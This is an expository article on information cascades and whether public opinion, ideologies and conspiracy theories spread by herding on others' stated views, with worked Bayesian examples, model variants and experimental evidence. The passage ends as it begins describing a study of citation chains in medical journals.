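# Belief cascades: whether public opinion, ideologies and conspiracy theories spread by herding on observed views

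## The claim that public beliefs spread by herding

An information cascade occurs when the earlier choices of other people outweigh a person's own evidence, so that the person's best choice no longer depends on that evidence. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain fads, fashions and sudden swings in behaviour. Several authors have since applied it to public opinion, particularly to ideologies, false news and conspiracy theories, which explain an event by the secret actions of powerful people and are sometimes true. Whether it fits those cases is an open question, because people come to agree for many other reasons.

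In *Cybercascades*, a chapter of the book *#Republic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a conversation among friends. Mary thinks climate change is a serious problem and says so. Joan, who was unsure, adopts Mary's view. Carl has no reliable information of his own and goes along with them. Don now faces three friends who agree, and he would need a lot of confidence to reject their view.

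Don has heard three people express the same view, but on the simplest reading only Mary contributed any evidence. Joan had no opinion until she heard Mary's, and Carl adopted his from the two of them. Their view happens to be correct, so this process can spread a true belief as easily as a false one.

In economics, a private signal is a piece of evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. Mary's might be what she read in a scientific report. Social learning means changing one's beliefs after observing what others do or say, or what results they get. Joan, Carl and Don are all doing this. It isn't foolish, since, as Sunstein points out, hardly anyone has direct information on whether the earth goes around the sun or whether dinosaurs existed.

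How far Don should move is a matter for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(claim true | signal) = P(signal | claim true) × P(claim true) ÷ P(signal)

Suppose that Don starts at even odds and that a private signal like Mary's is right 70 percent of the time. Mary's opinion then moves Don to (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 70 percent. If Joan and Carl also had independent signals of the same quality, the three opinions together would move him to 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 percent. But Joan and Carl had no signals of their own, so Don should stay at 70 percent. If he moves to 93 percent, he has counted Mary's signal three times. Treating copied views as independent evidence is called naive inference. Sunstein warns in the same chapter that people who see a hundred others say something tend to assume that they made a hundred separate judgments.

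Don may also agree publicly without being persuaded. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) distinguish the judgment a person holds privately from the one they express in public. Their example is an official who considers a waste spill harmless but makes worried speeches about it to avoid being accused of insensitivity. Other people can respond only to the speeches, so economists use the term "belief cascade" for stated beliefs. It means an information cascade in which the belief a person reports no longer depends on their private signal.

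### Who makes the claim

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein wrote mainly about scares over pollution and food. They attributed these to availability cascades, a mixture of learning from others, social pressure and repetition. They also applied the idea to the rise and decline of McCarthyism, feminism, the religious right, and the long survival and sudden fall of communism. Some of the cascades they described were confined to one part of society, so that one group might come to agree that global warming is a fraud and another that the US government engineered the AIDS crisis.

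Sunstein has kept returning to the theme. The examples in *Cybercascades* include the belief among American conservatives that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, and the belief among many parents that vaccinations cause autism. Sunstein argues that one group believes something while another believes the opposite because information travels fast inside the first group and does not reach the second. In *Conformity*, Sunstein (2019) presented the study of conformity more generally as a way to understand social media and fake news. Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule also based an argument about conspiracy theories on the same idea.

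The economists who developed the theory are more guarded. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues reviewed three decades of work on it in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024). They note that several authors have suggested that the rise and fall of ideologies, conspiracy theories and fake news "are information cascades". They show that cascades in stated beliefs are possible in principle, but add, "Whether belief cascades occur in practice is an empirical question." The only data they cite at that point come from a study of how unfounded claims spread through chains of citations in medical journals, a very different setting from mass opinion.

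Their one-line summary also makes Kuran and Sunstein sound bolder than they were. They wrote in their 1999 article that "purely informational cascades are the exception rather than the rule", because social pressure is rarely absent. There are therefore two claims to distinguish. The first is that public beliefs spread because people learn from each other's views and stop using their own evidence. The second is that this happens alongside fear of disapproval and constant repetition. The second claim is much easier to defend but much harder to test, since almost any pattern of opinion will fit some mixture of learning, fear and repetition.

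Another difficulty with the word is that Kuran and Sunstein's definition covers social learning of any kind. They define an informational cascade as what happens when people with incomplete information base their beliefs on the apparent beliefs of others. In their example, Ames signals a belief that a waste dump is dangerous, Barr drops major reservations because Ames believes it, Cotton begins to take the danger seriously because of the other two, and Entin eventually concludes that the shared opinion of so many friends "cannot be wrong". By the arithmetic above, Barr's reservations should cancel Ames's opinion if the two are equally well informed. Barr gives way only if Ames seems to know more or if the reservations were weak to begin with. Entin's reasoning is naive inference, because Kuran and Sunstein describe the claim as gaining credibility with each apparent believer, whereas someone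 who understood that the later believers were copying would stop counting them.

*Conformity* defines a cascade more strictly. At a certain point people stop relying on their private information, and from then on the statements of others add nothing new. This is close to what the economists mean by the term.

Other researchers use the word "cascade" differently. Data scientists use it for the record of who passed a post to whom, whatever their reasons. *Online Conspiracy Rabbit Hole as a Semantic Cascade* (Rao and Greve, 2026) uses it for the path of a single person who takes up one conspiracy theory and then moves quickly to others close to it in meaning. Either pattern could arise without anyone setting aside private evidence to follow the crowd, so neither is evidence that public beliefs spread by herding.

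### Herds and cascades

The strict notion of herding dates from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published a model of what he called herd behaviour. People choose among a continuous range of options, only one of which pays. Some receive a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, and they cannot tell which. The first few choosers can settle on a wrong option and lead everyone else to follow. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently set out a model with a simpler choice, to adopt or reject, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), which gave the phenomenon its usual name, an informational cascade. Their example is an academic paper under review. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper will lean towards rejection. A third referee, who learns of two rejections, will lean further, even though the paper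 may be no worse than those the journal accepts.

Both models are about actions. *Learning from the Behavior of Others* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1998) recommended the approach to political science and the study of crime, but applying it to opinions is a further step.

A herd is a run of people who all act alike, whatever the cause. Joan, Mary and Carl are a herd. Don is in a cascade if Don would give the same answer even with contrary evidence. Suppose Don has a private signal against the claim, as strong as Mary's in favour. If Don understands where the friends' opinions came from, the two signals cancel and leave Don at 50 percent, so Don's own evidence still affects the answer. Suppose instead that Joan also has an independent signal, and it agrees with Mary's. Two signals in favour and Don's one against put the claim at 70 percent, while a favourable signal would have put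 Don at 93. Don is now in a cascade, answering "yes" in both cases, and a listener can no longer tell which signal Don had.

Notice that Don's private confidence still moved, from 93 down to 70. It is the spoken answer that has stopped carrying information.

Herds have several other causes. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues listed four that earlier writers had proposed. Societies punish deviants, which can keep a dictatorship in place. Some choices, such as driving on a particular side of the road, work better when others make them too. People may simply like to conform, as with bell-bottom jeans. Or early adopters may explain the benefits to later ones, which leads everyone to the right answer if communication is honest and takes no effort. The later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues adds that people may have independently seen the same information, as when a million people watch the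 same broadcast and each draw the same conclusion.

A cascade need not produce a herd, according to the survey. In some versions of the theory, one person disregards a private signal and the next person does not. People can also act alike without a cascade. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, they would all make the same choice, and they would be right. Unanimity is therefore poor evidence for or against a cascade.

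### Three marks of a cascade

Something other than agreement has to give a cascade away. The theory yields three candidates.

The definition of a cascade implies that what people do or say should not respond to their private evidence. If some of them are privately given good reasons for doubt, their stated view should stay the same. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory, where they control the evidence. Outside it, researchers rarely know what private signals people had, although Bikhchandani and colleagues think that text and social-network data now offer usable proxies. Fear has the same effect, however, because a person who expects punishment for dissent will also keep repeating the accepted view after learning that it is false. Asking people anonymously should help separate the two explanations. A frightened person's answer should change, while someone in a cascade thinks the majority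 is probably right and will say so either way.

Another mark of a cascade is path dependence, where the final outcome depends on the order in which people act or speak. For example, two of four people might have signals in favour and the other two signals against. In the simplest model, everybody after the first two adopts if the favourable pair go first and rejects if the unfavourable pair do, although the evidence is the same in both cases. Finding path dependence in public opinion would count against the view that people are responding separately to the same facts. It would not single out cascades, because sanctions, shared benefits and a taste for conformity can also make the outcome depend on history, as Bikhchandani and colleagues accept.

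The 1992 paper relies most on the remaining feature, fragility. A uniform behaviour is fragile if a small piece of public news can overturn it, even after a long time. A cascade begins as soon as other people's visible choices slightly outweigh one person's own evidence. Later choices add no information, so the thousandth follower is no surer than the first, and a modest announcement can reverse the behaviour. If people conform because of sanctions or a taste for conformity, the behaviour instead becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. The paper's examples of sudden change include unmarried couples living together, which was scandalous in the 1950s and hardly noticed in the 1980s, and the rejection of communism in Eastern Europe, which began in Poland and spread rapidly.

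These illustrations are rather loose. Sexual attitudes changed over thirty years in which much else changed too. Communist governments punished dissent, so their collapse fits at least as well with people ceasing to hide what they thought. The authors concede in a footnote that behaviour held in place by sanctions can also be sensitive to small shifts under particular conditions. They argue that cascades normally drift towards such a tipping point, whereas other kinds of conformity are near one only by chance. To identify cascades by that difference, a researcher would need many cases, including ones where nothing happened.

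A belief that has lasted a long time may still be fragile. The *Online Appendix* to the 2024 survey discusses work by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum on courts that follow each other's rulings. A mistaken line of rulings can last for years because the Supreme Court, which could overturn it, seldom reviews a question on which lower courts agree. Testing for fragility requires a real case in which people in the supposed cascade heard and believed contrary news that was too weak to move a well-founded consensus.

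### What "best modelled as" would require

A conspiracy theory or an ideology is best modelled as a cascade only if learning from others' views explains something about its spread that fear, repetition, the appeal of the story or loyalty to a group does not. Showing that the model could generate the pattern is not enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues allow that several of these forces work together in most applications. They also point out that average behaviour alone often cannot reveal whether a group influenced its members or whether the members were already alike. Knowing who spoke first helps, since later speakers cannot have influenced earlier ones, but an outside event may still have prompted each of them in turn.

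The believers must also have had some evidence to set aside, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Kuran and Sunstein describe Barbara Quimby, a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that became notorious for buried chemical waste. Quimby wept before television cameras about the danger. She had analysed no water samples, and her fears came entirely from acquaintances and the news. Her belief did not depend on her private signal, but only because she had none. Most people are in the same position when they hear about a secret plot in a distant capital. What they come to believe depends on whom they trust. The simplest cascade model leaves this out, because everyone in its queue is equally well informed.

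## Information cascades: when ignoring your own evidence is rational

In the simplest cascade model, people decide one at a time, in a fixed order, whether to adopt or reject something. Adopting is right in one state of the world and rejecting is right in the other, and the two states are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p > 1/2. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. They care only about being right, and if the earlier choices and their own signal together leave the two states equally likely, they follow their own signal.

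The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues names the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can infer it from her choice. If she adopts and Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, it exactly cancels hers, and he rejects under the rule for ties. Bob's choice therefore reveals his signal as well.

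If both of them adopt, Carol knows of two favourable signals. Even if her own is unfavourable, favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones two to one, so adopting is still more likely to be right. With p = 0.6, she estimates that chance at 60 percent if her signal is unfavourable and 77 percent if it is favourable. She is in a cascade because she adopts whatever her own signal is.

The fourth person learns nothing from seeing Carol adopt, because Carol would have adopted whatever her signal was. The fourth person is therefore in the same position Carol was in, and so is everyone after. The social belief, the probability that an outsider with no private signal would give to adopting being right, stays at 69 percent however many more people adopt.

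If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals cancel and Carol decides as though she were first in the queue. People therefore use their own signals in pairs until some pair agrees. With p = 0.6, a pair is right together with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and wrong together with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They split the remaining 48 percent of the time, and a split only restarts the process. So the cascade that finally forms is right with probability

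p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

which comes to 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.69.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cascade after two people | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Wrong cascade after two people | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| No cascade after two people | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Final cascade is correct | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| One person deciding alone is correct | 0.60 | 0.70 |

On average, fewer than four people use their own evidence before a cascade begins, so the evidence of everyone after them goes unused. If 101 people with p = 0.6 pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 98 percent of the time.

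Copying still makes sense for each person, who is wrong 31 percent of the time in a cascade and 40 percent of the time alone. But it makes people more likely to be wrong together. If everyone decides alone, about 40 percent of the population is wrong every time, whereas in the queue almost everybody is wrong about three times in ten and almost everybody is right the rest of the time.

These figures depend on the rule for ties. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues had undecided people toss a coin. Bob's agreement with Ann is then weaker evidence, since he may have had an unfavourable signal and adopted because of the toss. The final cascade is right 63 percent of the time for p = 0.6 and 75 percent for p = 0.7, so with weak signals the crowd is only slightly more accurate than one person acting alone.

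The order of the signals matters as much as their quality. Two favourable and two unfavourable signals produce opposite cascades depending on which pair comes first. If the signals alternate, no cascade has formed after four people, and the fifth can still act on their own signal.

### How easily a cascade breaks

Suppose a cascade of adoption has been running for years with p = 0.6, and a public report exactly as reliable as one private signal counts against adopting. Two favourable signals and one unfavourable signal are now public, so the social belief falls from 69 to 60 percent. If the next person's own signal is unfavourable, they are at even odds and follow it, so their choice again depends on their own evidence.

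The survey's formal definition of fragility requires only this. It is a weak requirement, because the next person may well have a favourable signal, which would restore the cascade to full strength. The arithmetic implies that most wrong cascades survive a single contrary report. Such a report leads to the opposite cascade about 42 percent of the time when the original cascade was wrong, and about 12 percent of the time when it was right.

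Wrong cascades are much less likely to last when public information keeps arriving. The 1992 paper models a queue of a thousand people with p = 0.75. The chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81 percent without public signals, 86 percent with one on average, and 98 percent with ten.

The paper cites a possible real case, a New Mexico village where growers took up hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 after the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. This shows how fast a practice can collapse, but the villagers had eaten the corn, so they knew much more about it than if they had only watched a neighbour plant it.

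A public report can also make later decisions worse if it arrives too early. Suppose a report that is right 61 percent of the time arrives before Ann decides, while private signals are right 60 percent of the time. Everyone follows the report because no single signal outweighs it, and people late in the queue are right 61 percent of the time instead of 69. The same thing happens if the others know that Ann is slightly better informed than they are. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which keeps the most respected opinion from settling the matter at the start.

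The model also limits how sure anyone can become. With p = 0.6, nobody's confidence passes 77 percent, however large the crowd. People who reason as the model assumes would therefore not become certain of a contested claim based on weak evidence and many fellow believers.

### Fads

A mere suspicion that the facts have changed can also break a cascade. In the 1992 paper's example, signals are right 90 percent of the time, undecided people toss a coin, and a cascade has almost certainly formed by the hundredth person. The state then has a 10 percent chance of being redrawn. A new draw matches the old state half the time, so there is a 5 percent chance that the right choice has changed.

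Before that point an outsider would be 94 percent sure that a cascade of adoption was right. The possible change brings this down to 89.6 percent, slightly less than the reliability of one private signal. If person 101 has an unfavourable signal, they now put the chance that adopting is right at 48.8 percent, and they reject. If person 102 also has an unfavourable signal, they reject as well and a cascade of rejection begins. The probability of two unfavourable signals in a row is

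0.8956 × 0.1² + 0.1044 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0935

where the first term covers the case in which adopting is still right and the other covers the case in which it is not. Behaviour therefore reverses at least 9.35 percent of the time, though the right choice changes only 5 percent of the time. If people could see each other's signals, the two rates would be nearly equal.

Most such swings have a good cause, although Bikhchandani and colleagues describe them as seemingly whimsical. Of the reversals that make up the 9.35 percent, roughly half correct a cascade that was wrong from the start, about two-fifths follow a real change, and only a tenth are false alarms.

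The example is also rather sensitive to its assumptions. If signals are right 80 percent of the time instead of 90, person 101 still has a 53 percent chance of being right to adopt after an unfavourable signal, so the reversal never comes. If undecided people follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a change has to reach 9 percent at p = 0.9, or 24 percent at p = 0.6, before anyone's signal affects their choice again. So fads of this kind are possible under the theory, but it gives little reason to expect them.

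### What if some people have very strong evidence?

In the simple model, no signal is more accurate than p. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied signals that vary in strength. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure any one of them can make a person deciding alone. They are unbounded if there is no limit, so occasionally somebody gets evidence strong enough to outweigh any given crowd.

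A wrong herd can last indefinitely if signals are bounded. With unbounded signals, everyone from some point on chooses correctly. However long a wrong herd has lasted, someone eventually gets a signal strong enough to go against it, and the people who come later can infer that the dissenter had a good reason.

People can herd on the wrong choice without a cascade in the strict sense. The survey gives an example in which each person's signal is a number between 0 and 1. When rejecting is right, all numbers are equally likely. When adopting is right, higher numbers are more likely than lower ones, and a signal near 0 is half as likely as when rejecting is right. The strongest possible evidence against adopting therefore gives odds of two to one. As more people adopt, the social belief that adopting is right rises towards two-thirds, the level at which even that evidence would change nobody's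 choice, without ever reaching it. Each person could still receive a signal that would lead them to reject, but from some point on nobody does, and a herd that settles on adopting in this way is wrong a third of the time. Economists call this a limit cascade.

Smith and Sørensen also allow for people who want different things. An onlooker then can't be sure whether a choice reflects what someone knows or what they like. Beliefs can settle at a point where past choices reveal nothing decisive. Learning then stops without a herd, because people of each type keep splitting between the two options.

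According to the survey, the distinction between a world where overwhelming evidence is extremely rare and one where it does not exist may matter little in practice, since no data could tell them apart. So the fact that a few insiders often know the truth about a public question for certain may not be much reason to expect the public to learn it eventually.

Even when people eventually settle on the right choice, it can take a very long time. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study how many people choose wrongly along the way. With unbounded signals the number is always finite, but its average can be infinite, because occasional runs of errors are enormously long. Whether the average is finite depends on how often very strong signals occur. Let F(x) be the probability that a person's own signal leads them to give one of the states a chance of x or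 less. If F(x) shrinks like x to the power α as x approaches zero, the average is finite when α is below 1 and infinite when α is 1 or more. The average is infinite, for example, when private beliefs are uniform between 0 and 1, even though good evidence does not seem scarce in that case.

Brandl and colleagues also find that, for the class of signals they consider, a well-meaning planner can't make the average time finite by controlling what each person finds out about earlier choices. People who learn a lot about earlier choices follow them, so their own choices reveal little, while people who learn less reveal more but make more mistakes. Offering money to those who go against the crowd works only if the planner can keep making large offers without limit, though the expected payout can be tiny.

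Without a strict cascade, learning no longer stops permanently, but private evidence still goes to waste, and a long run of error is still likely enough to matter. The survey points out that very slow learning may look exactly like no learning to an observer.

### Coarse choices and partial views

Cascades form easily in the simple model because people can only say yes or no. If Ann could name a probability, everyone could work out her signal from it, and people in a long enough queue would eventually learn the truth. This matters for opinions because people sometimes express them as a bare yes and sometimes with a degree of confidence. But a finer scale does not always prevent cascades. If nobody can name a figure above 75 percent, everyone who is surer than that gives the same answer, and a cascade can start there. Adding an attractive compromise to the options can also make a cascade more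 likely, because people may settle on it before their choices have revealed much.

The two-state assumption also matters. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, describes investors who don't know whether an asset is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. Buying is profitable if the asset is undervalued, and also if it is overvalued, because investors can ride the bubble. Each investor gets a noisy reading of the true state. An extreme reading can nearly prove that the asset is at one end of the range, but a middling reading never proves fair value, because either end could have produced it. If the three states start out equally likely, the best possible evidence for fair value raises its probability from 33 to only 45 percent. Everyone therefore buys from the start, and nobody learns anything from others' purchases, even though some readings are nearly conclusive.

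Chen then also lets the investors sell a small amount, which is most profitable when the asset is overvalued. With this option, they learn to choose correctly whatever their starting beliefs. Their choices now help to distinguish the two extremes, and once one extreme is all but ruled out, a strong signal can favour fair value over the other. Chen also finds that with three or more states, the same signals and payoffs can lead to the truth from some starting beliefs and to a wrong herd from others. With two states and a limited set of options, starting beliefs don't affect which of these outcomes is possible, as long as people rule out neither state at the start.

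People rarely see every earlier choice. The survey reports that wrong cascades can still occur and last when each person sees a random sample of earlier choices and signals are bounded. If the samples are small, though, people may never all make the same choice, because someone always happens to see a dissenter.

When people can count earlier adoptions but not rejections, and don't know their own place in the queue, a cascade of adoption becomes almost certain in a large population, whether or not adopting is right. A rumour may spread under similar conditions, since those who believe it repeat it and those who dismiss it often say nothing. But if people know roughly how late they are hearing it, they can treat a shortage of believers as evidence against it, and a cascade of rejection becomes possible.

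People can make better decisions when fewer of them see what others chose. If the first ten people with p = 0.6 decide without seeing one another's choices, the eleventh can use all ten signals and is right 75 percent of the time instead of 69. *Informative Imitation* (2026) models people who differ in what they know and in what they would give up by adopting. A herd in that model can become more informative as uninformed people become more likely to join it, so some of the usual worries about ignorant followers may be too simple.

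The fixed order of the queue is another simplifying assumption. If people can choose when to act, those with the best evidence have the least to gain from waiting. In one version that the survey describes, everybody waits until the best-informed person acts, and then all the rest copy at once, so the whole cascade rests on a single signal.

### When evidence has a price

So far everyone has received a signal for free. Suppose instead that getting one takes a little time or money. Ann gets one. Bob can see that a signal contradicting hers would only bring him to even odds, so it couldn't improve on copying her, and he copies her without getting one. Carol knows that Bob copied Ann, so she does the same. The whole queue is now right only when Ann is, which is 60 percent of the time.

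This version suggests that most people have no evidence of their own on distant events because looking into them is not worth the trouble once others seem to know. Unbounded signals don't solve the problem, since nobody acquires them. Conversation doesn't solve it either if asking people for their reasons takes any effort, because at some point it becomes easier to copy.

Some people do investigate, and they may publish what they find. *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) adds this to the model. Anyone can check a claim at a cost c. The check produces public proof with probability r if the claim is true, and nothing if it is false. Being right is worth 1, and whoever reveals proof gets an extra reward V, which might be money or reputation.

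Take a true claim that everyone rejects, and a person whose private signal in its favour brings them back to even odds. There is a ½ × r chance that checking will produce proof. Proof would turn a mistaken rejection into a correct endorsement and earn the reward, so checking is worthwhile if

½ × r × (1 + V) ≥ c

If checks on true claims succeed half the time and there is no reward, this person will give up as much as a quarter of the value of being right in order to check. One success ends the cascade permanently because everyone can see the proof. In the simple model with p = 0.6, a person in a rejection cascade who gets a favourable signal still sees only a 40 percent chance that the claim is true, so they will give up slightly less to check.

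Cheredina and Lukyanov extend the result to any wrong cascade at this boundary, including one in which everybody accepts a false claim. The result is less reassuring in that case because no check can prove the claim false. An investigator can at most look, find nothing and stop endorsing it. The difference between the two cases matters for conspiracy theories, because documents can prove that a secret plot existed, but when a search finds no plot, believers can still say that the plotters hid it well.

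## Cascades in stated beliefs rather than actions

The cascades described so far depend on all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a farmer plants the new corn or a journal editor accepts a paper, because these choices hide how close the person came to choosing differently. But a belief can have any strength, from certainty that a claim is false to certainty that it is true.

Suppose Ann, Bob and the rest of the queue each honestly announce a probability that a claim is true, and that private signals are right 60 percent of the time. Ann announces 60 percent if her signal is favourable. Bob then announces 69 percent if his is favourable too, and 50 percent if it isn't. Each person's announcement is higher or lower than the one before, however late they speak, so it always reveals their signal and no cascade can form. A listener needs to hear only the latest number, because it takes account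 of all the earlier evidence. If 60 of the first hundred people have favourable signals, the hundredth announces 99.97 percent.

Cascades return if people say only "true" or "false". In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, people speak in a known order, and each has heard some or all of the earlier speakers. They say "true" if they think the claim's probability is above one half, "false" if they think it is below, and follow a fixed rule, such as tossing a coin, if it is exactly one half. Nobody lies, and people might well choose to speak this way if they wanted a reputation for being right. Saying "true" plays the same role as adopting did in the earlier model, so two matching reports at the start are again enough to fix everyone else's answer.

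People speak so coarsely mainly because they lack time and attention. When asked about a car, they generally say whether they like it, but not how sure they are. A speaker may also be vague on purpose. In a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's gives only a rough version of what they know. Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that people simplify for their own benefit. Someone who concluded after careful thought that a claim is "probably true" may remember only "true" when chatting with friends, and would then be sincere in saying it.

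Listeners can make a cascade less accurate by reading too much certainty into what others say. If Bob takes Ann's "true" to mean that the claim is certainly true, he repeats it whatever his own signal. If everyone after him makes the same mistake, the whole cascade depends on Ann's statement alone and is right only 60 percent of the time.

### How sure a believer can be

The earlier model's limit on confidence also applies to stated beliefs. With p = 0.6, a person who has heard only "true" is never more than 77 percent sure, however many people have spoken. Someone who mistook ten such reports for ten separate pieces of evidence would be 98 percent confident before considering their own evidence.

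| Confidence of a person in a "true" cascade | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal disagrees | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| No signal of their own | 69% | 84% | 99% |
| Own signal agrees | 77% | 93% | 99.9% |

Followers should therefore be only mildly confident if the original evidence was weak, but they can reasonably be almost certain if it was strong, so great confidence alone does not rule out a cascade. People should not grow more confident as more join in, whatever the value of p. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the general form of this limit the Two-Signal Principle. If signals have a maximum strength, people never learn more from others' choices than they would from two signals of that strength.

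Followers should also change their minds easily, though some more easily than others. With p = 0.6, a person who is 60 percent sure the claim is true reaches even odds after one more piece of contrary evidence and starts saying "false" after two. A person who is 77 percent sure starts saying "false" only after four. Contrary news should therefore persuade the private doubters well before it persuades everyone else.

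Those doubters also make it possible to check whether the cascade is right. About 60 percent of the people in the cascade are at the higher level of confidence if the claim is true, but only about 40 percent are if it is false. A pollster could tell the two cases apart by asking a thousand of them how sure they are, even though all of them would answer "true" if asked only whether the claim is true or false.

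Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, tested these predictions on 96 students in Strasbourg. The students guessed in turn which of two urns a computer had picked, knowing that urn A had a 55 percent chance of being picked. Each saw the earlier guesses and one ball, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. In half the sessions they also stated how likely each urn was, and earned more for accurate probabilities. A student who has not yet seen a ball, and who sees only guesses for urn A, should be 71 percent sure of it after one guess and no surer after seven. Instead, the students' confidence kept rising, close to the level that would have been reasonable if everyone had followed their own ball.

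Other students saw the same guesses but got a ball that was a better clue. It indicated the right answer four-fifths of the time, so it should always have outweighed the cascade. When the ball contradicted the cascade, these students followed the ball in only about a third of 107 cases, and in fewer than one in six once the majority had reached four.

Another matching guess did give the students a little information, because only 64 percent of those whose own ball contradicted a majority of two followed the majority. By that figure, the guess was worth roughly a fifth as much as seeing a new ball, far less than the students' stated probabilities implied. The most likely explanation for the gap is naive inference, which makes a cascade much harder to break than the theory predicts.

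### Likes, scales and polls

A like is a very coarse way to express an opinion, which seems to favor cascades. But people who disbelieve a post often leave no trace, so others can count adoptions but not rejections. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, found that if people in this situation also don't know their own place in the queue, a cascade can form only on the visible option. Herrera and Hörner, in *Biased Social Learning*, assumed that people arrive at random times, so a low count could mean many refusals or few visitors. In their model, cascades can be more or less likely than usual, depending on how the signals are distributed.

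Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social learning with partial and aggregate information*, then tested this set-up in a laboratory. Participants sometimes herded on the option they couldn't see others choose, which the theory had ruled out, and they herded on the visible option less than it predicted. A large number of likes is therefore rather weak evidence of a belief cascade, even before allowing for people who liked a post because it was funny rather than because they believed it.

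With a five-point scale, whether a cascade forms depends largely on the cutoffs between answers. Suppose that "agree" covers probabilities from 55 to 80 percent, "strongly agree" covers anything higher, and the two kinds of disagreement mirror these. If private signals are correct with probability p = 0.6, then once two people have said "agree", the next person's estimate is either 60 or 77 percent, depending on their signal, and they say "agree" either way. The extra options don't prevent a cascade here because nobody becomes confident enough to say "strongly agree".

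If "strongly agree" begins at 75 percent instead, the third person's answer does reveal their signal. A cascade starts only when one kind of signal outnumbers the other by four, and it is right 84 percent of the time instead of 69. If people name a probability rounded to the nearest ten percent, the figure rises to 92. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude in *Do many possible action choices render cascades unimportant?* that cascades can matter even with more than twenty options, depending on how accurate the signals are.

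An opinion poll can be very informative even though each answer is coarse, because it adds up many of them. If a thousand people with p = 0.6 answer without hearing one another, about 600 say "true" when the claim is true and about 400 when it is false. *Consensus and Disagreement*, a 2023 paper on how opinions spread through networks, accepts that coarse answers can cause herding, but it likewise suggests that the share of neighbours giving each answer may be an accurate guide for someone who has many neighbours. To learn from a poll, however, the reader has to know what share to expect if the claim is true and what share to expect if it is false.

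That is hard if some respondents are copying. Suppose half of them repeat an established "true" and the other half go by their own signals. If the claim is true, 80 percent say "true". The result is the same if the claim is false and two-thirds of respondents are copying. Published polls make such copying more likely. According to research on US presidential primaries that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, people rate a candidate more highly after favourable polls, even when tactical voting cannot explain it, so the next poll may partly repeat the last one.

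### A friend who gives reasons

The obvious remedy for cascades is for people to explain why they hold a view. In an experiment described in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), larger groups learned faster than small ones when members could see each other's evidence as well as their choices. When members could see only the choices, group size made no difference.

Passing on some of the evidence may not be enough, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which each person hears all the earlier verdicts and also learns the private signal of the person just before them, so every signal reaches somebody else. Ann and Bob say "true", so everyone knows of two favourable signals. Carol then says "true" whatever her own signal is, but Dan, the fourth speaker, learns her signal. If Carol's and Dan's signals are both unfavourable, the evidence is evenly balanced, so Dan follows his own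 signal and says "false", and the cascade ends.

If Carol's signal was favourable, Dan knows of three favourable signals and says "true" whatever his own signal. He also says "true" if Carol's was unfavourable and his is favourable. People further back can tell only that Carol and Dan did not both have unfavourable signals. This is slightly favourable evidence, and it is enough to outweigh the two signals that each later person knows directly, even if both are unfavourable. The cascade then lasts for ever. With p = 0.6, a cascade that survives Dan is right 75 percent of the time, a small improvement on 69 percent. The extra evidence makes the verdicts more reliable, which makes it easier for later people to disregard the evidence in front of them.

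Friends also garble what they pass on. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies facts passed along chains of people, each of whom may get the message backwards. If each person does so 10 percent of the time, a message is right 66 percent of the time after five steps and 55 percent after ten. A listener who hears from enough separate chains can still work out the truth if they know how often each kind of error occurs.

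A listener who is even slightly unsure which way the errors tend to go can't settle the question however many chains they hear from, and they learn almost nothing from very long chains. Hearing mostly good reports about avocados and cholesterol might mean that avocados improve cholesterol, or that people like to exaggerate their benefits. Nobody in this model sets aside evidence to follow someone else's verdict, so there is no cascade. A population can still remain wrong or divided about a claim because its evidence is second-hand.

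### A chain of citations in medicine

Medical journals are a good place to look for a real belief cascade because they record who said what, when, and on whose authority. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected every relevant English-language paper indexed in PubMed up to October 2007, which gave 242 papers linked by 675 citations about the claim.

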